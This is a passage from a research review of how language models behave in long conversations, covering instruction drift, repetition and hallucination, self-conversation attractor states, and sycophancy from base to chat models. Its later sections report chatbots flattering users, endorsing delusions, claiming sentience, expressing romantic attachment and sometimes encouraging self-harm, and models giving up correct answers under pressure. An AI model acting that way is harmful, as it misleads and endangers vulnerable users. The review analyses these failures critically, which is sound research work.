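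A simpler test suggests that some of these failures concern retrieval. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of paired random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer window scored only 45.6 per cent at its worst position. When the request also appeared before the list, it scored 100 per cent. The model could evidently use the whole window, but it did much better when the request was available as it processed the list. In a chat session, a model processes turn 3 before the user has asked the question at turn 150. However, putting the question first made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so the question's late arrival can't explain all of the failures.

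The Llama 2 tests were limited to 4,096 tokens, about a fifteenth of a 60,000-token session, and the curve may change shape over longer distances. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, places facts at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. The start, where system prompts go, was often a good position in the shorter contexts but may be the worst one in a very long session. Testing matched pairs of base and chat models at these lengths would be more informative about late-session failures than the 2023 comparison.

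### Instruction drift within eight rounds

Finding a fact when asked for it is easier than following a standing instruction through a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested instruction following by having two copies of Llama 2 70B chat talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or with lots of joy.

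To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a fixed question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and generated the reply again. A short program scored the reply from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that it was in French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs drawn from 100 system prompts.

Over the eight rounds, the copy under test gradually followed its own instruction less and its partner's instruction more. It had never seen the partner's instruction, so it could only have picked this up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept to its system prompt better, but its adherence still fell by about 10 per cent. Li and colleagues ruled out the partner's instruction as the cause of the drift after a further run in which the partner had no system prompt.

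The explanation they propose is attention decay. They tracked the share of attention that falls on the system prompt while the model writes,

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention from position $t$ to token $i$. If attention were uniform, a 100-token prompt would have a share of 20 per cent after 500 tokens and 10 per cent after 1,000, no matter who wrote them. In the Llama 2 7B head they plotted, the share instead stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their mathematical account of a simplified model attributes the drops to the other speaker's text. A model's own output stays close to the prompt in the space of its internal representations, whereas text from outside can lie anywhere.

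If that is right, a base model writing alone is a poor baseline for instruction drift. Li and colleagues point out that a base model completing a text is like a chat model in the middle of a single reply, where the share hardly falls. This is another reason to give the base model a transcript that includes the user's messages.

The evidence that attention decay causes the drift is fairly weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed the two occurring together. They also measured drift in a 70-billion-parameter model but plotted attention in a much smaller one, for one head over 12 conversations. Tokens that receive a large share of attention don't necessarily have a large effect on the output, because the effect also depends on what the head passes on from them. The conversation partner was also a copy of the same model, usually with its own instruction, which is quite different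 from a human user.

Their remedy, which replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ in every head, with $k < 1$, comes closer to a causal test. At $k = 0.8$, a share of 10 per cent becomes about 16 per cent. For a given loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, the remedy kept Llama 2 70B chat at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did. More attention to an instruction therefore makes it more effective, but this doesn't show that a loss of attention had weakened it. Extra attention could also strengthen the instruction relative to the partner's messages, even if its own influence had never declined.

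Li and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B's chat model gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention than the base model did. They credit RLHF, although SFT could also be responsible. Either way, post-training seems to have reduced the effect without removing it. If an over-optimised reward had caused the effect, one would expect post-training to have increased it.

### Whether repeating the instruction restores the behaviour

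If a model drifts because its instruction is too far back, repeating the instruction should restore the behaviour. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest four messages on a clinical scale of ADHD symptoms from 0 to 54.

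One group of conversations had no intervention. In the others, the model received one of three prompts: the full description of the student, a two-sentence reminder to follow it, or a new instruction that a separate model wrote based on which symptoms were too weak or too strong. The prompts came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its first value. The last column of the table shows how much each intervention reduced the rate of decline after turn 8, compared with no intervention.

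| Prompt | Timing | First score | Last score | Slower decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | When score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

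The 87 per cent figure leaves out the steep fall between turns 4 and 8, before any intervention could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 19.9 points with no intervention and by 7.7 with behaviour-specific instructions, about 61 per cent less. Those instructions drew on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the instructions to the scoring.

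Repeating the full description mostly stopped the decline for a while but didn't restore the original behaviour. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a repeated description and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. The short reminder only slowed the fall, to 0.6 points per interval, compared with 4.8 without it. The intervals without a prompt include the steep early fall, which exaggerates both differences.

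The design probably understates the effect of repeating the description. Each prompt applied to one reply and was then removed from the context, but the judges rated that reply together with a later one that had no prompt, so a full recovery in the first reply could look like a small rise in the average. The reminder that Ding and colleagues used had a much more lasting effect. An experiment that kept the repeated description in the context and scored each reply separately would show how much of the behaviour returns.

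It is also unclear how much of the decline is a failure to follow the instruction. The friend kept asking about lectures, group work and homework, and a student who has already described losing their notes may have less to say about it later. The judges saw only the latest messages, so they would have scored this as a loss of symptoms. The four models that played the student also served as the judges, and Leins and colleagues did not check their scores against human ratings. They also tested no base models, so their results can't show whether the decline begins in pretraining.

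### From a lost behaviour to its replacement

Even if distance fully explained why a model stops following an instruction, it wouldn't explain what the model does instead. A model that stops following an instruction to reply in French could return to its default language, copy the user's language or mix the two. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the new behaviour came partly from the partner's messages. One would expect such imitation from next-token prediction, and it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message largely predicts where a reply falls on the Assistant Axis. The students in the ADHD experiment seem to have moved towards more ordinary behaviour, which could be the models' default. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trained preference for agreeable replies may contribute, but they did not test this.

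A system prompt is text in the context, so later messages can push it further back. Safety training changes the model's weights, so messages can't push it out of the context window. A long conversation could still outweigh that training, but only if the conversation had a strong influence itself, and weak use of distant text would limit that influence to recent messages. Weaker use of distant context therefore doesn't by itself explain why delusion-linked behaviour would grow as the context lengthens.

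Forgetting could cause some safety failures indirectly. In OpenAI's example of a suicidal user, the first mention of intent may have lost its influence by the time the model gives the harmful answer. A later question about medication might then look harmless, and the model could answer it as it would for anyone. If forgetting is the only cause, the same question in a new conversation should get much the same reply. If it gets a safe reply instead, something in the accumulated text is also making the model's answer worse.

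## Long runs compared across training stages

Researchers can find out which late failures begin in pretraining by giving the same long task to models at different stages of training. They have done this with lists of facts and, less thoroughly, with conversations between two copies of a model.

### Lists that ask for more answers than exist

For *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues wrote 95 questions about well-known facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each question had a short, complete set of answers, but the prompt asked for 25 and ended with the number 1 to start the list. With greedy decoding, a model that runs out of true answers has to stop, change the subject, make something up or repeat itself.

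The first appearance of an answer counted as correct or as a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact), and every later appearance counted as a repetition. In one example, a model that had to list 25 planets in the solar system gave the eight planets, then Pluto and four asteroids, and cycled through the asteroids for the other 12 answers. It then wrote out the question again and started the same list.

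Larger base models, and those with more pretraining, made up more answers and repeated fewer. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself, while later checkpoints gave more correct answers but also more false ones. The trend was the same for questions about made-up people, which had no correct answers. Pythia models with under a billion parameters hallucinated about 15 per cent of the answers, and larger ones hallucinated over 30 per cent.

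On average, instruction-tuned models repeated fewer answers than their base models and hallucinated more. The change was larger in the Olmo and Llama families than in Dolly, a lightly tuned version of Pythia. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject and so gave fewer answers of every kind. About the same share of its answers were false as in the base model.

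Dolly's developers trained it only on example answers, so the shift from repetition to hallucination doesn't require training with a reward. The Llama 2 chat models had also gone through RLHF, which could have contributed to their larger shift, but so could more extensive fine-tuning.

Ivgi and colleagues describe a three-stage progression in which degenerate text (patterned lists and reworded versions of earlier statements) comes between repetition and hallucination. The middle stage has less support than the other two because the comparison of base and tuned models counted only repetitions and hallucinations.

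Degeneration in biographies was measured separately by dividing the number of different tokens by the length of the text. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens usually scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Llama 3 8B's score fell more slowly, but still faster than the human text's.

These results make it harder to compare base and chat models by the form of their failures. When a base model runs out of facts, it may loop, while the chat model built on it may write a fluent falsehood. The same gap in knowledge could cause both failures. So if a chat model makes things up late in a session where its base model would loop, that alone is not evidence that a reward caused the failure.

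Base and tuned models also end their output differently. Developers usually pretrain a model on sequences of a fixed length, so a base model seldom learns to stop. After a list, the base models typically started another list, repeated the first one or continued in another format until they reached the token limit. Tuned models more often produced an end-of-reply token, although some also lost the list format more often.

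Short replies can hide a model's tendency to loop, because a model that stops after 300 tokens never reaches the point where its base model would start repeating itself. A long chat session removes part of this protection, because each new user message makes the model write again with all its earlier replies still in the context.

### The order of failures within one list

Within a single list, base models tended to go from correct answers to hallucinations and then to repetitions. More training shifted their behavior in the opposite order, from repetitions to hallucinations to correct answers. Llama 3 8B followed a similar course when it wrote a biography of an actress. It began with real film roles, invented parents and brothers for her, described the film roles again in different words and finally repeated whole sentences.

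To measure the order in the lists, Ivgi and colleagues ranked correct answers above hallucinations and hallucinations above repetitions. Their score is the share of adjacent pairs of answers in which the second ranks no higher than the first. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake.) The list of planets scores 1, while the same 25 labels in random order would average about 0.67. All 14 base models in the published test followed this order far more closely than chance, both under greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.5.

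Part of the order follows from the way the answers are scored. A repetition can't come before the first appearance of the same answer, and once a model has named all eight planets, no correct answers are left. The random orders used for comparison weren't subject to either limit, so the test overstates how surprising the pattern is. Models could start repeating themselves as soon as they ran out of true answers, so their tendency to make things up first is still informative.

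The published test of the order of the stages includes no instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether a tuned model goes through the same stages more slowly or never reaches the last one.

Changing the decoding or the prompt mostly replaced one failure with another. A higher temperature reduced repetition in Pythia-12B but produced more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. When the researchers stopped asking for exactly 25 answers, larger Pythia models still repeated less and hallucinated more than smaller ones. Nearly all the tuned models hallucinated more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

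### Two copies of one model in conversation

In a self-conversation, two copies of one model answer each other without a human. An attractor state is a kind of text that a model's long runs repeatedly end up producing from different starting points.

In early 2026, researchers in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, tested a range of chat models for attractor states. They had each model talk to a copy of itself in 30-turn conversations, each starting from one of five open invitations, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The system prompt described each copy only as a helpful assistant.

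The runs with models from the large companies ended in different ways. GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept issuing new versions of them. Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented compound words. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 questioned each other's honesty, said goodbye and then exchanged empty messages.

Several readers of the results pointed out that the open invitations may have encouraged some of this. The experimenters tried a more specific prompt, asking GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. The copies began with ordinary questions about climbing styles, moved on to scripts for settling arguments about how gyms grade their routes, and ended by repeating two short slogans about grades.

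In another conversation between copies of GPT-5.2, the system prompt forbade them to design systems or frameworks, but by turn 22 they were offering each other a branching menu of choices. When the experimenters kept this rule and also set climbing as the topic, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs, though it became a very technical diagnosis of how a climber loses grip. A specific topic can evidently keep a model off its usual subjects without changing its manner much.

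### Olmo from fine-tuning to release

The experimenters also ran the test on checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Its developers had trained one line, Instruct, to answer directly and another, Think, to write out its reasoning first. The experimenters removed the written reasoning from the Think conversations. The table describes the conversations at each stage.

| Line | Stage | Text of the conversations |
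|---|---|---|
| Think | SFT, step 1000 | Safety-policy bullet points with a growing chain of postscripts, repeated word for word |
| Think | SFT, step 6000 | Identical messages exchanged in all five conversations |
| Think | RL, steps 50 and 500 | Substantial discussions of physics, gene editing and a light-producing squid |
| Think | RL, step 2300 | Very short, meditative messages about being present, in four of five conversations |
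| Think | Release | Similar messages in two of five, with another conversation still discussing the Fermi paradox |
| Instruct | SFT | Polite offers of help, locked into two-message loops between turns 2 and 11 |
| Instruct | DPO | Varied material, including a web-programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot advanced |
| Instruct | Release | Varied topics, with some long farewells that changed their wording each time |

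The most complete loops came during SFT, which uses no reward. They became more uniform as SFT went on, and at step 6000 every conversation locked into a verbatim cycle. After DPO, the Instruct line produced much more varied conversations. If over-optimised rewards were the main cause of the loops, the later stages should have made them worse.

The content changed differently from the form. Early RL checkpoints discussed specific subjects, while the one at step 2300 mostly wrote about stillness and waiting. Reward could have caused this, but five conversations per checkpoint are too few to tell. If each conversation has a fixed probability of ending this way, the four out of five at step 2300 are compatible with a probability anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, and the two out of five at release with about 5 to 85 per cent. The apparent improvement between the two could easily be due to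 chance.

The late RL result also provides little evidence about over-optimising a reward model fitted to human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's rewards came from automatic checks for mathematics, programming and precise instructions, and from a judge model's scores for general chat. There is no obvious reason why checking mathematical answers would favour meditative messages. The judge model's scores might have favoured them, but the experiment did not test this.

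A reader who commented on the results calculated how much a standard compression program could shrink each file of conversations. Repetitive text shrinks more. Files from the Think line's SFT checkpoints shrank by factors of 17 to 54, compared with about 16 after DPO, 15 to 17 at three RL checkpoints, and 17 at release.

These figures fit the impression that SFT produced the most repetition. They don't establish a trend within SFT, because the four files from step 1000 covered the whole range from 17 to 54. The comparison also includes no files from step 2300, where the meditative messages were most common. Compression ratios also depend on a file's length and formatting, so the differences don't measure repetition alone.

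The earliest checkpoint the experimenters ran had already been through 1,000 steps of SFT, so the comparison does not include the base model. One of them thought the repetition in early checkpoints resembled base-model behaviour, but this is an untested impression.

### Debates between copies

Ko and Geiping used a more structured task, in which two copies of a chat model debated 20 social and policy questions, such as whether college should be free, for 20 turns each. One copy received arguments in favour and the other arguments against. The researchers listed ten models, but most analyses covered fewer: eight in the main test of where conversations end, seven in debates between different models, and six in the tables of conversational traits. None was a base model, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in ten-turn debates.

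To compare endings, Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. They subtracted the average for each topic so that a debate about zoos and one about taxes would not seem different merely because of their subject. For each model, they then compared the last replies with those of the nearest other model. Their basin separation score for model $A$ is

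$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)},$$

where $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an ending from $A$ and an ending from $B$, and $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s endings from their own centre.

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence that a model's endings are separate from those of its nearest rival. But the score is always at least 1. If $B$ is the nearest rival and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets, the formula becomes

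$$S(A)=1+\frac{W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W(A)}.$$

Neither term in the numerator can be negative. Two models with identical sets of endings would still score 2.

Other results are better evidence of differences between models. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when items are closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. Grouping the endings by model gave a score of 0.066, and grouping by topic gave −0.032. The separation by model was weak but larger than expected by chance. Repeated runs also ended in similar regions, as did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend.

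Many of these conversations did not converge on a single point, although the word "attractor" can suggest that they would. From the first turn to the last, replies became less spread out across topics in three of the eight models, including Gemini Flash, and more spread out in the other five. Ko and Geiping therefore describe broad regions where a model's conversations tend to end.

### Similar trends with different content

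Many of the debates became more repetitive as they went on, with less varied vocabulary in each reply and more overlap in wording from one turn to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, this overlap rose to between about 0.67 and 0.85 in the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 in Claude and Grok.

Successive replies did not become more alike in meaning the way they did in wording. In several cases, their similarity in meaning stayed level or fell while the shared wording increased. These replies resemble a list that follows a pattern more than a verbatim loop.

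Ko and Geiping also had a judge model score individual turns. The table compares average scores from turns 1 to 3 with those from turns 18 to 20. Agreement is scored from −1 to 1, and flattery and commentary on the conversation are scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Agreement, early to late | Flattery, early to late | Commentary, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.48 |
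| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.07 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.15 |

Agreement rose in all six models as the debates went on, even though the debates gave the speakers opposing sides. Flattery rose in three models and fell in the other three. By this measure, only Claude Haiku came to spend nearly half its turns commenting on the conversation itself.

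Agreement may have risen because preference training made all six models inclined to agree, or because each model picked up its partner's arguments simply because they were in the context. A debate between two copies of each base model, written as a plain-text transcript, would help separate these explanations.

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each model's ending usually fell between its own typical ending and its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent of the way towards its partners on average, while Claude Haiku moved 27 per cent. A model's behaviour with a copy of itself is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour with a human user, who may change the subject or leave.

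### The "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4

The best-known attractor state was found in Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in the model's 2025 system card, a developer's published report on a model and its tests. According to Ko and Geiping, conversations between two copies typically began with philosophical exploration, turned to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

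Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other's last message. If the tone became 10 per cent stronger with every message, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages. This compounding could occur in any model that continues from its own text, but the initial lean towards gratitude might come from post-training. Both pretraining and reward could therefore contribute under this explanation.

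The debates suggest that such compounding often does not happen. Flattery fell over time in half of the models in the table. When neither copy had to defend a side, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposals, and the copies did not push each other towards steadily more extreme opinions.

The subject of these conversations also changed in later Claude models. In the MATS experiment, the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 spent much of one conversation discussing whether their apparent frankness was sincere. In the debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the pattern of the exchange, while one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 still ended with phrases about shared stillness. The set-ups differed from Anthropic's, so these results can't show which change in training was responsible. They do suggest that the content of an attractor state can change between versions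 while a tendency towards shorter, emptier messages remains.

### Whether attractor states are a return to base-model behaviour

One of the MATS experimenters suggested that a long self-conversation takes a chat model so far from its training that it falls back on base-model behaviour. Self-conversations are unusual because one helpful assistant offers to help another, whereas training conversations normally include a user who wants something.

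The loops give the idea some support, because base models also repeat themselves and self-reinforcement can keep a repeated message going. But fully reverting to base-model behaviour should also weaken the assistant's character. In one conversation between two different models, they exchanged farewells for the last dozen or so turns. This repetition resembles a base-model loop but sounds like an assistant in its courtesy. Base models can write farewells too, but the polite offers of help from Olmo's SFT checkpoints come even more clearly from fine-tuning.

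The order of the Olmo results also fits the hypothesis poorly. All five conversations were looping at step 6000, whereas loops left over from pretraining would be expected to fade as SFT continued. Instruction tuning usually lowers a model's entropy, so fine-tuning may produce loops by leaving the model with very few likely replies. In that case, a chat model could loop like a base model without having reverted to base-model behavior.

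The experimental set-up could also cause part of the repetition. If a model answered a farewell with another farewell 90 per cent of the time, the exchange would continue for nine more farewells on average, unless it reached the turn limit first. In an ordinary chat, the user closes the window after the first or second farewell. Claude's empty messages may similarly be a sensible response to a program that keeps prompting for replies after the conversation has finished.

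A commenter on the MATS results reported much longer unaided runs, in which the output of SmolLM-135M, a very small language model, was fed back into it for up to 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With only the latest 64 tokens in context, the text often escaped repetition. With 256 tokens, its entropy fell almost to zero by token 15,000 and never recovered. The result is informal and concerns a tiny model, but it suggests that a longer context can make a loop harder to leave, even without a second speaker.

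A fair test would give the Olmo base model the same five openings, written as a transcript between two assistants, and run each one many times for 30 turns. If the base model looped on a wide range of subjects while the SFT model looped on offers of help, pretraining could explain the repetition and fine-tuning could explain the content. If the base model wandered or became incoherent without looping, fine-tuning would be the more likely source of both the repetition and its content.

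## Agreement and validation late in conversations with people

In conversations with people, unlike self-conversations, a user might believe what the model writes. The most serious failures reported in long conversations with people are agreement, flattery and support for delusions, which are also the failures that look least like base-model degeneration. For example, a reply telling a user that their theory of faster-than-light travel will transform physics can be fluent, coherent and free of repetition.

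### Chat logs from harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some logs came through a public survey and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The study tested no base model.

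After reading the logs, the team defined 28 codes, each for a type of message. Some apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person. Others apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient or dismissing evidence against the user's view. The team used Gemini 3 Flash, a chat model from Google, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

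The researchers checked 560 of these judgements by hand. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.08 for the code marking messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, so the counts for that code are unreliable. Two researchers reviewed every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

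The chatbot showed some sign of sycophancy in over 70 per cent of its messages according to one part of the paper, and over 80 per cent according to another. It attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56 per cent of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. All the participants had reported harm, so these rates don't measure how chatbots behave with users in general.

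Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each coded type of message, comparing messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. They continued for over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

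This result shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, not that they become more common near the end of a conversation. Comparing messages at the same relative position mostly compares long conversations with short ones, since a message halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10 messages after it, while one halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200.

The link between romantic messages and longer conversations also doesn't establish cause. Romantic messages might keep people talking, or people who want a companion might both talk longer and bring up romance. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so, which suggests that it often followed the user's lead.

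### Replaying the conversations with more context

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to an experiment on length. They took 677 conversation histories from 18 users in the same collection, most of them close to 20 messages long. At each user message, a current chat model received the real transcript up to that point and wrote its own reply. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply for one of 16 behaviours. (Some histories were used for more than one behaviour, so only 589 of the 677 were distinct.) The researchers discarded each reply and continued with the original transcript, so a bad answer could not affect what came next.

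All the tested models were chat models, and all showed some of the behaviours. Delusional behaviours, which include endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient, appeared in 11 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's replies and 70 per cent of Grok 4.20's.

To test the effect of length, the researchers added up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before each history and ran GPT-5.4 again. The share of replies to users with suicidal thoughts in which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 per cent with no added messages to 41.1 per cent with 350. The histories for this behaviour came from only six users.

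The researchers also estimated the effect of length while holding constant how often the behaviour had already appeared in the assistant's earlier replies. The table shows the results next to GPT-5.4's rates in the main test, which had no added context.

| Category | Rate in the main test | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship, such as romantic interest | 11% | About +6 points |
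| Delusional | 16% | About +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | 63% | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | 21% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating harm | Under 1% | Not distinguishable from zero |

So GPT-5.4 became more likely to endorse delusions and express attachment as the context grew, even after this adjustment. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. If a model flatters a user because its earlier replies were flattering, the adjustment removes the effect that would make a long session worse, so a flat result after adjustment doesn't show that flattery stays level in real sessions.

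The earlier replies in these transcripts were mostly GPT-4o's. GPT-5.4 was continuing a conversation that another model had led astray, and it might never have reached that point on its own. When Moore and colleagues replayed the histories to GPT-4o, 50 per cent of its replies were delusional, compared with 86 per cent in the original transcripts. They had chosen passages that contained harmful replies, so a new reply from the same model would tend to be milder. The original product may also have had a system prompt or a memory of other conversations that the replay lacked.

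The replay method would suit a base model well, since the transcript is fixed and the model writes only one reply. But the researchers could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer contexts and have not released those contexts, so outsiders can't repeat the test of length.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Evidence on base models comes from much shorter tests. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. They gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter.

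Counting changed answers would mix two things: how strongly the sentence influences the model, and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. The researchers therefore measured them separately. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the sentence suggests. Firmness is the gap between them without the suggestion, and push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that gap:

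$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_s,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $\text{gap}_s$ is the same gap with it. The model can adopt the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

For example, suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the suggestion divides those odds by five, the suggested answer becomes more probable. If a chat model starts with 0.98 and 0.005, or 196 to 1, the same fivefold reduction leaves odds of about 39 to 1 and the answer doesn't change. The chat model looks more independent, but the suggestion changed its odds by the same factor.

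Post-training increased firmness by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and question set, but improved accuracy much less. So in this single-turn test, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the push was at least as strong.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, but more to some sources than to others. A professor's claim moved each model more than the claim of a stranger whom the prompt described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of sentences in each base model and its released descendant, on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same sentence had the larger effect in both models. The user's own insistence had more effect than the professor's, which would be odd if the models treated claims purely as evidence.

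Much of this effect comes from the mere mention of an option, though, rather than from deference. A sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the professor's effect. In the base models, a professor or the user added only about one logit to this, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the addition was between two and four logits, or a factor of about 7 to 55. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 stayed near the level of their base model. The pattern in the first three looks like the amplification that Shapira and colleagues described, in which training strengthens an existing tendency. But this comparison covers all of post-training, so a reward may not be the cause.

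### Giving up an answer when the user objects

Capitulation means giving up an answer because the user objects without offering new evidence. Yao and colleagues tested this by letting each model answer a question and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They ran each base model in the chat template of the corresponding chat model. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

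They also sorted each model's questions into five equal groups by how firm its answers were. Three base models mostly kept their answers, giving up almost none in the firmest group and 20 per cent or fewer in the others, except for the two least firm groups in Qwen2.5. The released chat models gave up over half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest.

The fourth base model, OLMo 2, stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the researchers excluded it. They tested separate SFT and DPO checkpoints only in the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 lineages, so the change from base model to SFT can be measured only from the Llama 3.1 base model to Tülu 3. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated more than any later stage, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to the released model.

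The contrast between base and chat models is weaker when the user names another answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly. Most of them switched almost as often when their original answer was firm. But the Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time, however firm its answer had been. On its firmest answers, the Qwen2.5 base model switched more often than its chat version, which did so about a quarter of the time. Only the Mistral base model stopped switching as its answers became firmer.

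"Largely absent from base models" is thus a fair description of capitulation when the user only objects, but not when the user names an alternative answer. The exception on one of the other question sets is consistent with this, since the base models were less steady on questions with only two options, where rejecting one answer also reveals which one the user prefers.

### Yielding across 30 lineages

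Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining, and reached a rather different conclusion. They used short moral accounts with two possible verdicts, wrong or acceptable, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and ran every account with each verdict. The user then stated an opinion, questioned the verdict or wrote a neutral sentence, and the model gave a second verdict.

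The neutral sentence is a necessary control because a weak model may change its verdict for no reason. Capitulation to a stated opinion is the extra chance of a change,

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\right],$$

where $r$ is the verdict that the researchers supplied and flip is the probability that the model abandons it. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the supplied verdict 46 per cent of the time even after the neutral sentence, which is almost a coin toss. A model has to hold to a verdict before pressure can dislodge it.

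In most lineages, capitulation was already present before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, $S$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when developers introduced data that included instructions, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from the first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B fits the findings of Yao and colleagues better, because $S$ was only 0.10 in its base model and rose to 0.27 after SFT. Across 29 lineages, $S$ changed by a median of 0.11 between base model and release, rising in some and falling in others.

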